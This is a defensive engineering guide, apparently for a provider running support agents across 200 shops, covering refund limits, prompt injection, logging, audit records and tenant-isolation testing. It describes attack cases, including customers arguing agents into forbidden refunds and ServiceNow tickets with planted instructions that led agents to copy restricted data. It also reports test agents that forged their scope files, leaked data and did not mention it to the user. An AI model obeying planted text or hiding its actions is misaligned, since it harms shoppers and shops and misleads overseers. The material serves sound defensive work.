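Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models with 100 scripts in which a customer wanted something the company's policy didn't allow. The scripts succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, 28% at a hotel front desk, and 13% to 17% in shopping, banking and car sales. Other models judged the replies. The test scored only the first reply and gave the models no tools, so it mainly measures what an agent will promise rather than what it will do.

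Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* that attackers who planned their arguments around the company's policy did better than those who used standard tricks such as emotional appeals. Shops publish their returns policies, so real attackers can do the same.

The most detailed test, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gave six models a retailer's policy and 33 tools. Another model played customers who changed their story each time the agent refused. The agents failed in 39.3% of these conversations on average. Not every failure cost the retailer money, because where the policy allowed an alternative, the customer eventually asked for it, and failing to provide it also counted.

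Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed every time a customer wanted a refund without returning the goods, but never when a customer tried to return something after the deadline. A provider therefore can't assume that an agent which handles one kind of refund request well will handle another well.

The failure rate was even higher, at 56.3%, when customers first completed an honest, unrelated request. Repeating the policy before the attack made no difference for the two models the researchers tried it on. The provider should therefore keep the same limits even when a conversation starts with an honest request.

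### Which actions need approval

For each action, the provider should ask whether anyone can reverse it, how much it could cost and who would bear the loss.

| Action | Reversible? | Who bears the loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search help articles | Nothing to reverse | The provider, for model usage | Automatic, within a quota |
| Change a delivery address | Until the parcel ships | The shopper, if a thief has her account | Fresh identity check |
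| Refund up to $50, goods returned | Hard to recover | The shop, though it has the goods | Automatic |
| Refund up to $50, nothing returned | Hard to recover | The shop | Automatic within a daily cap |
| Refund above $50 | Hard to recover | The shop | Approval by a shop employee |
| Send an email | No | The recipient, and the shop's reputation | Automatic, from a template to a verified address |

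Whoever would bear the loss should usually approve the action. If a thief tries to redirect a shopper's parcel, a code sent to the shopper's phone protects her. But if the shopper falsely claims that a parcel was lost, asking her to confirm the refund achieves nothing, and only a rule in code or someone at the shop can block it.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. The shop should therefore send employees only the cases that code can't decide. The approval screen should show the order record and the carrier's data next to the shopper's claim, because the shopper may have influenced any summary the agent writes.

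### Eligibility rules in code

Like the provider's other limits, the refund rules belong in code rather than in the system prompt. Before the refund tool pays automatically, it could check that:

- the order belongs to the shop and shopper in the verified token
- all refunds on the order add up to no more than $50 and no more than she paid
- the return period hasn't ended, according to the server's clock
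- the money goes back to the card that paid for the order

Without the second rule, a shopper could ask for $50 four times on a $200 order.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on simulated retail, airline and telecom support. Software checked every tool call against 45 rules, using company records and a log of earlier events. Agents running on five small Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes without these checks and none with them. When the software also reported to the agent which rule it had broken, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without any checks. The difference was not significant.

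This result covers only the rules the researchers turned into code. When a model compared the conversations with the full written policy, it flagged 9.7% of them without the checks and still flagged 6.5% with the checks and explanations.

Some rules depend on what the customer said. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that the code checks in an earlier system, ToolGuard, had no access to the conversation and so couldn't enforce rules about the process, such as getting the customer's agreement first. *PolicyGuard* instead has a second model read the conversation and approve or block each call. Hashemi Rad and colleagues adapted both methods to their simulated retailer:

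| | No extra check | Checks in code | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with dishonest customers | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Success on honest requests | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |

The second model prevented slightly more failures but turned away many more honest customers. A provider can often avoid turning them away by recording the missing step. If the shopper agrees to an exchange by pressing a button, code can check that she pressed it. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact action and accept it only once.

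Claims that no record can settle, such as the one about the broken vase, still need a cap.

### A thousand accounts asking for $50

Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 accounts at one shop, each with a real order and a false claim worth $50. Even with the limit on each refund, the shop could lose 1,000 × $50 = $50,000. If code also caps the shop's automatic refunds at $2,000 a day, the attacker can get at most 40 of them a day.

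The attacker can return each day, though, and would collect the full $50,000 in 25 days if nobody noticed. He could also collect it in one day by spreading the accounts over all 200 shops, because five false claims at each shop total $250, far below the shop's cap. The provider therefore also needs a cap across all the shops, and somebody should investigate whenever refunds reach a cap, before it resets.

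A cap of $2,000 is also too high for most of these shops. The average shop has about 17 conversations a day, and if every one ended in the largest automatic refund, the total would be $850. Each shop's cap should reflect its own refund history.

The tool has to add a refund to the day's total before paying it. If 1,000 requests arrive together and the tool checks each one against the total before adding the others, all 1,000 can pass. The tool should check the cap and reserve the $50 in a single database step, then cancel the reservation if the payment fails. Sankar and colleagues use a similar reservation so that an agent can't repeat a one-time action while the result of its first attempt is unknown.

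The cap also lets an attacker block refunds to honest customers. Forty false claims filed just after midnight use up the day's $2,000, and everyone else has to wait. A competitor might do this even if it didn't care about the money.

The shop still owes an honest shopper her refund after the agent reaches the cap, so the agent should pass her claim to an employee instead of refusing it. The provider can also split the budget, for example into $1,500 for claims supported by a warehouse scan or the carrier's records and $500 for claims that rest on the shopper's word. An attacker without such evidence can then take only the $500, in ten refunds, while shoppers who have sent their goods back still get paid automatically. Releasing the $500 gradually over the day would stop him from taking it all at midnight.

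An attacker can also flood the employees with claims. Reviewing a thousand claims at three minutes each would take 50 hours. Code can limit the flood by allowing each payment card and delivery address only one unsupported claim every few months. Employees can first review claims from shoppers with long purchase histories, since those accounts are harder to create in bulk.

### Recipients, links and outside requests

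If a user can choose both the recipient and the text of an email the agent sends, he can send anything to anyone from the shop's address. Restricting the agent to the address on file isn't enough, because he can open an account with a stranger's address and have the agent write to it. The software should send only a verification link to a new address until the owner clicks it.

After that, code should fill in a fixed template from the order record. The code should leave out fields the user can write freely, such as the delivery note, because he could put a phishing message there. A daily limit for each recipient prevents him from filling somebody's inbox with genuine order confirmations.

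Links in the chat can also leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks a customer into pasting a malicious prompt into a support chat. The agent looks up her data and puts it in a link to the attacker's server, which receives the data when she clicks. An image can leak data without a click, because the chat window loads it automatically. The shop's chat window should therefore not load outside images, and code should build every link from a list of the shop's own pages.

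The agent's other tools shouldn't accept web addresses from the model either. If the agent has to read outside pages, the provider can route its requests through a server that connects only to approved sites.

An agent can also cause trouble just by making an offer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks for a car quote and tries to get the agent to offer a large discount. Their remedy, called context minimization, turns the request into a database query and removes the customer's message from the context before the model writes the reply. The message can still affect which car the software looks up, but the model can't follow any instructions in it about what price to quote.

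### Quotas for users, tenants and the provider

In the invented budget for the 200 shops, $5,000 a month pays for 100,000 conversations, or five cents each. A script that ran 10,000 long conversations at $1 each would add $10,000 to the bill. Quotas at different levels limit this in different ways:

| Quota for | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each user | One account that uses far more than the others | The attacker opens more accounts |
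| Each tenant | One shop that takes the others' capacity | The attacker uses up the shop's quota and locks out its honest shoppers |
| The provider | The total bill | When the quota runs out, the agent stops at all 200 shops |

The provider needs all three. It can also reserve part of each shop's quota for logged-in shoppers so that anonymous visitors can't use up the whole quota.

AWS sets limits by service tier in its clinic sample. The basic tier allows two requests a second, with bursts of five, and 50 requests a day. The premium tier allows ten a second, with bursts of 20, and 500 a day. The basic tier's daily limit would be too low even for an average shop in the example, which has 17 conversations a day of four messages each, or 68 requests.

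AWS's API Gateway counts requests separately for each API key, the code that identifies a caller, so tenants who share a key also share a limit. AWS's *Throttling a tiered, multi-tenant REST API at scale using API Gateway* uses one key for the whole free tier but five for the basic tier. If the four basic-tier clinics in the clinic sample shared one key, one clinic could use all 50 requests in about 25 seconds, and the other three would have no access until the next day.

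Without a quota for each shop, one shop's script could also use up the provider's own allowance. AWS limits each account to 1,000 requests a second to its agent runtime, across all request types, unless the provider asks for more. A quota of five a second per shop would guarantee that 200 shops stay within the limit, but much of the capacity would go unused. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP01 Design efficient multitenant agent deployment models* suggests a compromise for model capacity, in which premium tenants get a reserved amount and the rest share what is available.

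Limiting the number of requests doesn't control costs well, because one long document can cost more to process than 100 short questions. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes limits on tokens per minute as well as on requests. The provider can apply these limits to users or tenants named in the signed token. But if the rate-limit service is unavailable, the gateway lets requests through by default, and AWS warns against relying on rate limits alone for security. The refund cap should instead send claims to an employee whenever the tool can't read the day's total.

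The clinic sample also records how many tokens each clinic uses, but only after the agent has finished. This shows the provider where the money went but doesn't limit spending. To enforce a budget, software has to check how much is left before each call to the model. It should also limit the number of tool calls per message, so that one request can't keep the agent running indefinitely.

### Customer text in staff systems

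A shopper's complaint may become a support ticket, which an employee asks another agent to summarise. That agent may be able to read every order in the shop. If the ticket then goes to the provider's support staff, their agent may have access to all 200 shops.

AppOmni demonstrated the danger in ServiceNow's help-desk software, where agents could call on one another. An attacker who could create tickets, but not read other people's, planted instructions in one. When an administrator asked an agent to process that ticket, the agent called on a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. The agents ran with the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task.

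The Hacker News (2025) quotes Aaron Costello, who found the problem, as saying it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. ServiceNow also said the system was working as designed. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow had treated BodySnatcher, the impersonation flaw, as a bug and fixed it.

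ServiceNow's position is defensible in that the administrator was entitled to do everything the agents did, and customers can change the settings. But AppOmni says the software groups agents together automatically, often without customers noticing. Customers who don't know that two agents can work together have no reason to separate them.

AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, but its main advice doesn't require such a product. It recommends that a person approve any tool call that changes records or sends email. It also recommends that companies put agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call on another with wider powers.

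An internal agent has the same weakness, since the attacker in AppOmni's test had an account on the same system. But an employer can discipline whoever wrote the ticket.

### Dropping privileges or separating reading from acting

Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix was to involve a human. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer alternatives based on the rule that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

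The simplest way to follow the rule is to drop privileges. After the staff agent opens a shopper's ticket, software removes its tools for changing records, sending messages and reading other tickets. Sankar and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which agents could read the customer's own records and public data but, from the start, could not change anything. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, but the success rate on honest tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tests, where the honest tasks required no changes, the success rate on those tasks stayed the same.

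Dropping privileges only after the agent reads outside text would restrict it less in sessions without such text. But a ticket agent reads outside text in nearly every session, so it would lose most of its ability to act. The exact figures may differ for larger models, because the largest one tested had 27 billion parameters.

The alternative is to separate reading from acting. A model with no tools reads the ticket and can return only a value from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "late". Another model or ordinary code then uses the tools without access to the ticket. In a case like the ServiceNow one, planted text could then at worst produce a wrong category.

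This works well when the answer fits a category, a number or a yes or no. A summary is harder, because it is free text and can carry the attacker's instructions. An employee can read it, but software shouldn't pass it to an agent with tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version in which the reading model stores its answer under a label and the acting model passes the label to a tool without receiving the text. If the answer is an email address, the attacker may still have chosen it, so code has to check it before the system sends anything.

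A less strict method has the agent commit to a list of tool calls before it opens the ticket. Text planted in the ticket can't add a call to the list, but it can change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email to a colleague.

| Defence for a staff agent | What planted text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop privileges after reading | Distort the agent's answer | The agent can't complete tasks that need changes |
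| Separate reading from acting | Choose the wrong value from the list | Works only for answers in a fixed form |
| Fix the tool calls in advance | Change the contents of a planned call | The agent can't adapt its plan to what it finds |

Separating reading from acting suits ticket sorting best, because the agent can still update the ticket.

These defences suit the shop's own chat less well, because the shopper's first message is already untrusted. Dropping privileges after reading it would remove refunds from every session, and a plan based on a dishonest message would serve the dishonest shopper. For a customer-service agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead suggest accepting only requests that resemble those on an approved list, though this would turn away some honest requests that nobody anticipated. The shop provider can accept a wider range of requests if the eligibility rules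 and refund caps apply to all of them.

When a chat becomes a ticket, the software should record that a shopper wrote the text. Staff systems can then give the model no tools when it reads that text, even if an employee has since copied it into an internal note.

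## Keeping logs separate and using them to find abuse

A shopper's text goes into the ticket system and also into a trace that the provider's software writes for each conversation. The traces of all 200 shops usually go to one logging system, which the database's tenant filters don't cover. A company with an internal agent can often accept a single log, because every entry concerns its own staff and data. The shop provider has to keep each shop's entries hidden from other shops' readers, but it also has to compare entries across shops to catch an attacker who moves from one to the next.

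### What a trace contains

An ordinary web server log has one line per request, with the time, the network address, the page and a result code. A trace of the question about order 1042 could contain:

- the provider's general instructions and the shop's own
- the shopper's messages and anything the agent remembered about her
- the order record, including her address
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
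- the headers of each request, which may include her token

A trace brings together data that has separate access rules elsewhere in the system, so anyone who can open the trace can read all of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These additional records would help investigators, but they would also make the log more valuable to a thief.

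A trace can contain data that the model never received. The order lookup returns only permitted fields, but if the tracing software copies the database's response before code removes the other fields, the trace will include the shopper's fraud score.

Many developers record traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard. OpenTelemetry's library for OpenAI's models leaves out prompts and replies until a developer turns on content capture, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). The shop provider can therefore start by logging only the structure of each run and add text where it has a reason to.

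Credentials can get into traces by unexpected routes. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this happened in the company's own software, which passes requests to models from many companies. The software kept each request's headers for internal use and logged the results of guardrails that customers had written. If a guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, the headers went into spending logs and traces, including access keys in plain text. The bug didn't let callers reach other tenants directly, but anyone who could read the traces could copy a key. Logging only approved fields would have prevented this more reliably than removing listed secrets.

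### Recent leaks of stored conversations

Several companies' leaks of stored conversations came to light in 2026, and none required an attack on a model. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) reports finding three databases without passwords. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts, call recordings and call transcripts, and every file he sampled referred to Sears Home Services, a US repair company. When some callers didn't hang up, the assistant kept recording for up to four hours. Access closed the day after he reported the exposure. He could not establish whether Sears or a contractor ran the databases, or whether anyone else had read them.

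The 302.ai leak is closer to the shop provider's situation. 302.ai sells access to many companies' models, and Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* says it left over 144,000 chat logs in public storage, including some from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The manufacturer's customers may never have heard of 302.ai. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* says Cybernews found the files in early August and they were locked down a month later.

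Researchers find cases like these because anyone on the internet can open the storage. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a leak between two tenants inside one logging system, so the lack of news about such leaks is weak evidence that they are rare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, tested for such leaks in a system where each department of an organisation was a tenant with its own model. Of 20 log entries visible to a tenant, 2 were leaks. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, but the result shows that tenants' logs can leak even when each tenant has its own model.

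### Rules for the 200 shops

The provider could set these rules (the periods are examples):

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fields recorded | An audit record for every tool call, with the conversation's text in a separate store |
| Redaction | Code removes tokens, headers and card numbers before anything leaves the agent's server |
| Keys | Each shop's text has its own encryption key |
| Retention | 30 days for text and 13 months for audit records |
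| Provider's staff | One conversation at a time, for a stated reason, with a record of who read it |
| The shop | Its own shoppers' messages, the replies and the agent's actions |
| The shopper | Her own conversations and a list of changes the agent made for her |

Redaction is hardest in free text. Code can reliably drop a header by its field name, but a shopper may mention an illness anywhere in a message. Software that searches for such details will miss some, so the provider still needs the other rules. Replacing each detail with a label such as "address 1" keeps the conversation readable. If investigators later need the real address, they can look it up using the order number in the audit record.

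Separate keys make it easier to delete a shop's text when the shop leaves. The provider destroys the key, and every copy becomes unreadable, including those in backups. Encryption also helps if someone leaves the storage open, as long as the keys are stored elsewhere. Fowler, in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, says he moves on when he finds encrypted files because he can't read them.

A time limit works only if the deletion succeeds. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, 4 of 30 attempts to delete session data from a server failed because of network errors, a crashed program or a locked file. Their software sent each deletion request only once. The provider should repeat each request until the log store confirms the deletion, then search regularly for text that is past its limit. Staff investigating a possible leak need a way to suspend deletion for the sessions involved.

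Staff need to read some conversations to answer complaints, and the page where they read them needs the same protection as the agent. Bondu, which makes AI-enabled stuffed toys, had a web console that anyone with a Gmail account could open. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* says the console exposed over 50,000 conversations with children. Bondu required a login but didn't check whether visitors were authorized to read the transcripts. The shop provider should give a support employee a credential that works for only one shop and expires when the ticket closes.

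A shop needs its shoppers' conversations to settle disputes, but it shouldn't get the whole trace, because a hostile shop could use the general instructions and the results of the provider's attack detectors to prepare an attack on other shops. The list of changes that the shopper sees could also help her notice a thief using her account. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends a similar audit interface for end users.

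### An audit record that can reconstruct a leak

After 30 days only the audit record is left, so it has to be enough to explain a leak without the conversation. Most traces would not be: *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that current ones omit key fields and are poor evidence of who or what caused an action. Suppose the manager is working in shop 17 and the agent returns an order from shop 18. A useful record would look like this:

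```
time             14:03:22
request          r-88121
verified user    user-20417, password and one-time code
acting program   support-agent, process p-311
token            t-5529, issued for session s-774
shop in scope    shop-017
tool             lookup_order, order_id = 1042
filter applied   shop_id = 'shop-018'
records touched  orders/shop-018/1042, customers/shop-018/58213
decision         allowed, rule "manager may read orders"
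```

The shop in scope doesn't match the shop in the filter. A program can compare the two for every call and raise an alarm within seconds. The list of records touched shows whose data leaked, which the provider will need for breach notices. The list contains only identifiers, so the audit log doesn't become a second copy of the customer table.

The hotel system's log would not have revealed this leak. Baig and colleagues say the log records the tables a query touched but not the filter, so the entry for a query that uses the wrong tenant from the user's entitlement looks the same as the entry for a correct one.

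The database should supply the log with the filter and the shop of each record, because the agent's software can only log which data it was supposed to read. For example, if a reused connection is still set to shop 18 from the previous request, the software may log shop 17 while the database returns shop 18's rows. Baig and colleagues warn that such a leak may leave no sign in the audit trail.

The log should also include refused calls. The shopper gets the same reply for a mistyped order number as for someone else's order, but the log should distinguish the two, since repeated requests for other people's orders are much more suspicious than typing errors. The log can still miss attempts. In Baig and colleagues' trials over MCP, the tools without a hotel argument recorded no attempts to reach another hotel because a valid call couldn't name one, so the zero count doesn't show whether the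 agents would otherwise have tried.

Adding a hash to each log record makes later changes detectable. The hash is a short value calculated from the record and the previous record's hash, so if anyone edits an old record, its hash and every later one stop matching. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the provider should regularly copy the latest one to a system that the log's administrators can't change. Personal data should stay out of the hashed records, because deleting it would also make the hashes stop matching.

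*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 ms. The researchers could partly work out who was responsible for an action when the usual logs were missing, but the provider shouldn't depend on that. If the software can't write the audit record for a refund, it should pass the claim to an employee, but it can still search for help articles without a record.

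### When the log names the wrong person

Even a complete, unaltered log can attribute an action to the wrong person. If the log takes the user's name from the credential, it records the credential's owner, who may not be the person or program that used it.

In their experiment, Baig and colleagues kept the session files for all the trials in one directory, and some agents called the tool server with a file from a neighbouring trial. The server recorded each call under the trial named in the file, so one trial in which Claude had leaked nothing appeared to show it obeying an injected instruction. Each trial had lasted only a few minutes, so the researchers were able to use timestamps to find the misfiled calls and exclude them.

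The researchers had a similar problem with the 12 leaks in which agents forged their scope. Their first detector looked for session files in unexpected places and found only five of the leaks. It missed the other seven because the agent had overwritten the file it was given, so the location looked normal. The researchers found all 12 when they checked which hotel was active at each call. None of the agents mentioned the forgery in its answer to the user, so an agent's own account of its work can't replace the log.

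The same thing happens to the shop provider when a thief uses a shopper's password or token. It also happens if the agent calls the order service under one service account, because every log entry then names the agent instead of the shopper. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a service can often identify only the holder of the credential, not the whole chain of people and programs behind a request. The example record therefore lists the acting program and the session for which the login service issued the token. If token t-5529 turns up in a different session, somebody has probably copied it.

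Staff should treat the name in the log as a lead until other evidence supports it. Employers have particular reason to be careful, because they might dismiss an accountant for what a thief did with a stolen password.

### Three attempts at each of 50 shops

Suppose an attacker tries to look up other people's orders three times at each of 50 shops. If 2% of conversations include a failed lookup (an invented rate), an average shop with 500 conversations a month has 10 failures, and nobody will notice three more. All the provider's shops together have about 2,000 a month, so an extra 150 might pass for a busy month. But if the attacker makes all 150 attempts in one day, the provider will see about 217 failures that day instead of the usual 67.

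Even a slow attacker is obvious if the 150 attempts share something, such as a payment card or network address, because honest shoppers rarely fail at more than one or two shops. But the provider can see this only by comparing the shops' logs, which are kept separate so that no one can do that.

| Method | Result for this attacker | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate monitoring for each shop | Three failures at a time, with no link between shops | Staff must read many honest shoppers' conversations to investigate weak signals |
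| Central detection on reduced data | All 150 attempts, if they share a card or address | The provider can link one person's activity at different shops |
| Central detection on full traces | Also finds reused wording | One system, and the staff who run it, can read everything |

The middle option is usually best for the shop provider. Each shop's software would send the central system only the time, the shop, the type of failure and a pseudonym for the card or address. At the 2% rate, the central system would receive 2,000 records a month and nothing about the other 98,000 conversations.

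The pseudonym should be a hash made with a secret key. If the hash used no key, anyone could hash every possible phone number and see which one matches. A separate service should hold the key and replace it every month or so, which limits how long the provider can follow one person. An attacker who works over several months also gets a new pseudonym each time the key is replaced.

Even reduced data can reveal something sensitive. A pseudonym that appears at both a pharmacy and a glassware shop shows that the same person uses both, so anyone who identifies that person also learns that they use the pharmacy. If the pharmacies' contracts forbid linking users this way, the provider has to monitor the pharmacies separately and accept that it will miss some attackers.

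AWS's clinic sample collects similar data centrally. The software tags every log entry with the clinic and the user, and a query counts each clinic's requests. This count would reveal a flood of requests but not three careful attempts. The software identifies the user by reusing the memory key, which contains the doctor's email address, so the address appears in every entry. Building the key from the permanent user number would also keep the address out of the logs.

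If an attacker uses a new card and address at each shop, no shared pseudonym links the attacks. But once staff have investigated one attack, they can send its distinctive wording to each shop's own monitor. The monitor searches that shop's traces and returns only the number of matches, so the central system never receives the conversations.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests research on differential privacy for sensitive logs. This technique adds random noise to results so that they barely depend on any one person's data. It could protect shoppers' privacy in statistics the provider publishes, but it is poorly suited to this kind of detection because the provider is trying to find one person.

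### Sending traces to outside companies

Companies that sell monitoring tools can store and search an agent's traces for the provider. tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026) describes a firm where an engineer set up such a tool during a hackathon. The tool sent full prompts, including medical summaries and payment keys, to the vendor, which kept them for 400 days with no data-processing agreement. The post doesn't name the firm, so nobody can check the story. At the shop provider's volume, 400 days of traces would cover over 1.3 million conversations, compared with 100,000 under a 30-day limit.

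A monitoring vendor may also hold keys. In May 2026, hackers broke into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that they probably got the keys customers use to access AI models. Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected at least one customer, and three others had reported suspicious spikes in usage. The article doesn't mention stolen traces. The shop provider should redact traces before they leave its servers. If the vendor needs a model key, the provider should issue a separate one with a spending limit.

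The company that runs the model also receives customer data whenever a tool result containing it enters the context. Baig and colleagues count this as sending data outside the organisation, and in their later trials they replaced hotel names and reservation numbers with aliases before sending the data. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral promise in their documentation not to keep data from their paid APIs for long-term training, but may store it temporarily, for example for debugging. Such terms change and differ between products, so the provider should check its own contract.

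The model company's terms don't protect the provider's own copies, either. Chat & Ask AI, an app that gave users access to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, stored the conversations itself. A mistake in the app's database settings gave a researcher access to about 300 million messages, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*.

### Agents that read traces

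With 100,000 conversations a month, the provider may want an agent to summarise complaints or look for attacks. Some traces contain text written by attackers, so this agent faces the same danger as a staff agent that reads tickets. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a similar example, in which attackers manipulate monitoring data to steer the IT operations agents that read it.

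The summarising agent should therefore have no tools and read only one shop's traces at a time. An attacker could still get it to report that nothing unusual happened, so the alarms for failed lookups and mismatched shops should come from ordinary code that counts audit records.

### Evaluation and training

Engineers often turn a conversation that went wrong into a test case. The copy then remains after the 30-day limit, where every developer can read it. Privacy law may also forbid this. Baig and colleagues explain that the purpose limitation rule in the EU's GDPR and in Saudi law requires the processing of personal data to be necessary for its purpose. A test doesn't need the address a shopper gave for a delivery, for example, because an invented one works equally well. Engineers should rewrite the conversation with fictional details and check that the failure still occurs. If it occurs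 only with the real text, the test can stay in that shop's own data store, with a deletion date.

If the provider trains a shared model on the shops' conversations, the model can memorise parts of them and repeat them to users at another shop. Database filters can't prevent this. The provider also can't delete one shopper's data from the finished model as it would delete a database row, and may have to train the model again without it. A hostile shop could also stage conversations with fake shoppers to teach the model a habit that harms its competitors.

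The provider could train a separate model for each shop, but 500 conversations a month is probably too little data to be worth the cost. Its staff can get some of the same benefit by studying the failures and writing fictional training examples that contain no shop's text. The developer of an internal agent has more freedom to train on real conversations, but a model trained on payroll questions might reveal the answers to any employee who uses it.

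## Testing tenant isolation and responding to a leak

The audit records that expose a leak in production can also expose one in a test, before it affects real shoppers. A company with an internal agent mainly has to check that employees see only what their roles allow. The shop provider also has to test the boundary between shops. That test needs at least two shops, because a missing tenant filter has no visible effect when there is only one.

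### Two shops and four shoppers

The tester sets up shops A and B on a copy of the live system, with shoppers A1 and A2 at shop A and B1 and B2 at shop B. Both shops get an order numbered 1042. The tester then puts a marker, a random string such as `mk-7f3c9e21` that appears nowhere else, in every data store and records who owns each one. If A1's marker turns up in B1's session, the tester knows it came from A1's data.

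| Store | Where the marker goes | How other users try to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The delivery note on an order | Look up the order by number and run every report |
| Search index | A help article for one shop | Search for the article's own wording, then open it by number |
| Memory | A saved preference | Ask about it, search for it and fetch it by number |
| Cache | A reply to a common question | Ask the identical question straight afterwards |
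| Files | An exported order summary | Open its link, and list the folder from a sandbox |
| Traces | A chat message | Open the conversation page with the other session's number |

Each marker needs ordinary text around it, since vector search matches meaning and may not find a random string on its own. Searching for the record's own wording is a harsh but realistic test, because Gaire and colleagues describe a hostile tenant who words a query so that its embedding falls close to another tenant's documents.

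Five of the six stores hold private data, so four shoppers need 20 private markers, one per shopper in each store. The other three shoppers must not see that marker. The help articles need one marker per shop, which the other shop's two shoppers must not see. This gives 64 forbidden combinations of marker and user, 20 of them within a single shop, and a script can try them all in minutes. The tester should also create a manager who is authorized for both shops, open a session for her in shop A, and check that none of shop B's markers appear.

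The script should send these requests directly to the tool server with each user's own credential. The provider assumes that a hostile user controls every tool call, so the test doesn't need to get a model to make the calls. A smaller set of requests should go through the chat to test the code that assembles the model's context.

### Faulty credentials and busy servers

Software sometimes treats a missing or garbled restriction as no restriction. To test for this, the provider needs a test login service that will sign faulty tokens on request.

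| Credential | Correct result |
|---|---|
| None | Refusal |
| Expired a minute ago | Refusal |
| Shop changed after signing | Refusal |
| Issued for a different service | Refusal |
| Valid signature, empty list of shops | No rows |
| Valid signature, malformed shop number | Refusal |
| Valid for shop A, with a header naming shop B | Shop A's data or a refusal |

Baig and colleagues ran several of these tests on their hotel system. An empty or malformed scope returned no rows, and the server refused requests with no token or a bad signature. They also altered the tenant claims in seven ways, none of which widened anyone's access. During development, though, they had found that their code accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, so several group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel.

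Other faults appear only when sessions overlap. The tester can limit the system to one server process and two database connections, then send requests from both shops at once, so that each connection keeps passing between them. The tester should also make some requests fail halfway, because the code that resets a connection may not run after an error.

### Checking that permitted reads still work

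The tester also has to check the 24 permitted combinations, in which a user asks for a marker she is allowed to see, because a server that returns nothing to anybody would pass every test so far. Baig and colleagues, for example, sent a scope containing one valid tenant and two junk values, and got no rows. The code had dropped the junk as intended, but the test user had no data at the valid tenant, so the result would have been the same if the code had dropped everything.

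*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* counted wrongly withheld records as well as leaks. The memory service that leaked in 44% of forbidden searches also failed to return the record in 4 of 28 permitted ones. After the company fixed the fault in fetching records by number, the researchers confirmed that an agent with wider rights could still open all 36 records that the restricted agent could not.

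Newly written records can also take a while to become searchable. Until then, another customer's search finds nothing even if the filter is broken, so the tester should wait until a marker's owner can find it before searching for it as anyone else.

The test may also be faulty. Baig and colleagues found that one of their earlier checks recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned, so it could never fail. A provider can catch this by removing the tenant filter from a disposable copy of the system and checking that the test then reports leaks.

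### Why the agent's answer is weak evidence

*How we checked that AI teammate memory keeps work private*, a post on the user forum of the project-management company Asana, describes an informal test by two people. One asked Asana's agent to remember the date of a private party. When the other asked about the party, the agent could not identify it. He gave it a link to the task, and it replied that it had no access.

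This is a sensible test for a customer to try, but the provider can run a better one. The agent might have had the date in its context but declined to mention it, and a better-worded question could have brought it out. An agent can also invent a plausible order that belongs to nobody, which could be mistaken for a leak.

The tester should search for markers in the server's records, including database results, search results, tool results and the full context of each model call. A marker in the wrong customer's context counts as a leak even if it never appears in the reply.

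### What published leakage tests measure

Zhang and colleagues, whose Burn-After-Use system gives each department its own model, define a Cross-Tenant Leakage Rate. It is the share of an attacking department's prompts that draw out the target department's confidential information, averaged across all pairs of attacker and target. They set up personnel, finance and research departments, which make six pairs, and sent prompts such as a request for the finance department's budget plan.

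They report that no prompt succeeded but don't say how many they sent, so we can't estimate how often such prompts would succeed. The result is also unsurprising, because each department's model could access only that department's documents. The test would be much harder for a single agent with access to every department's documents.

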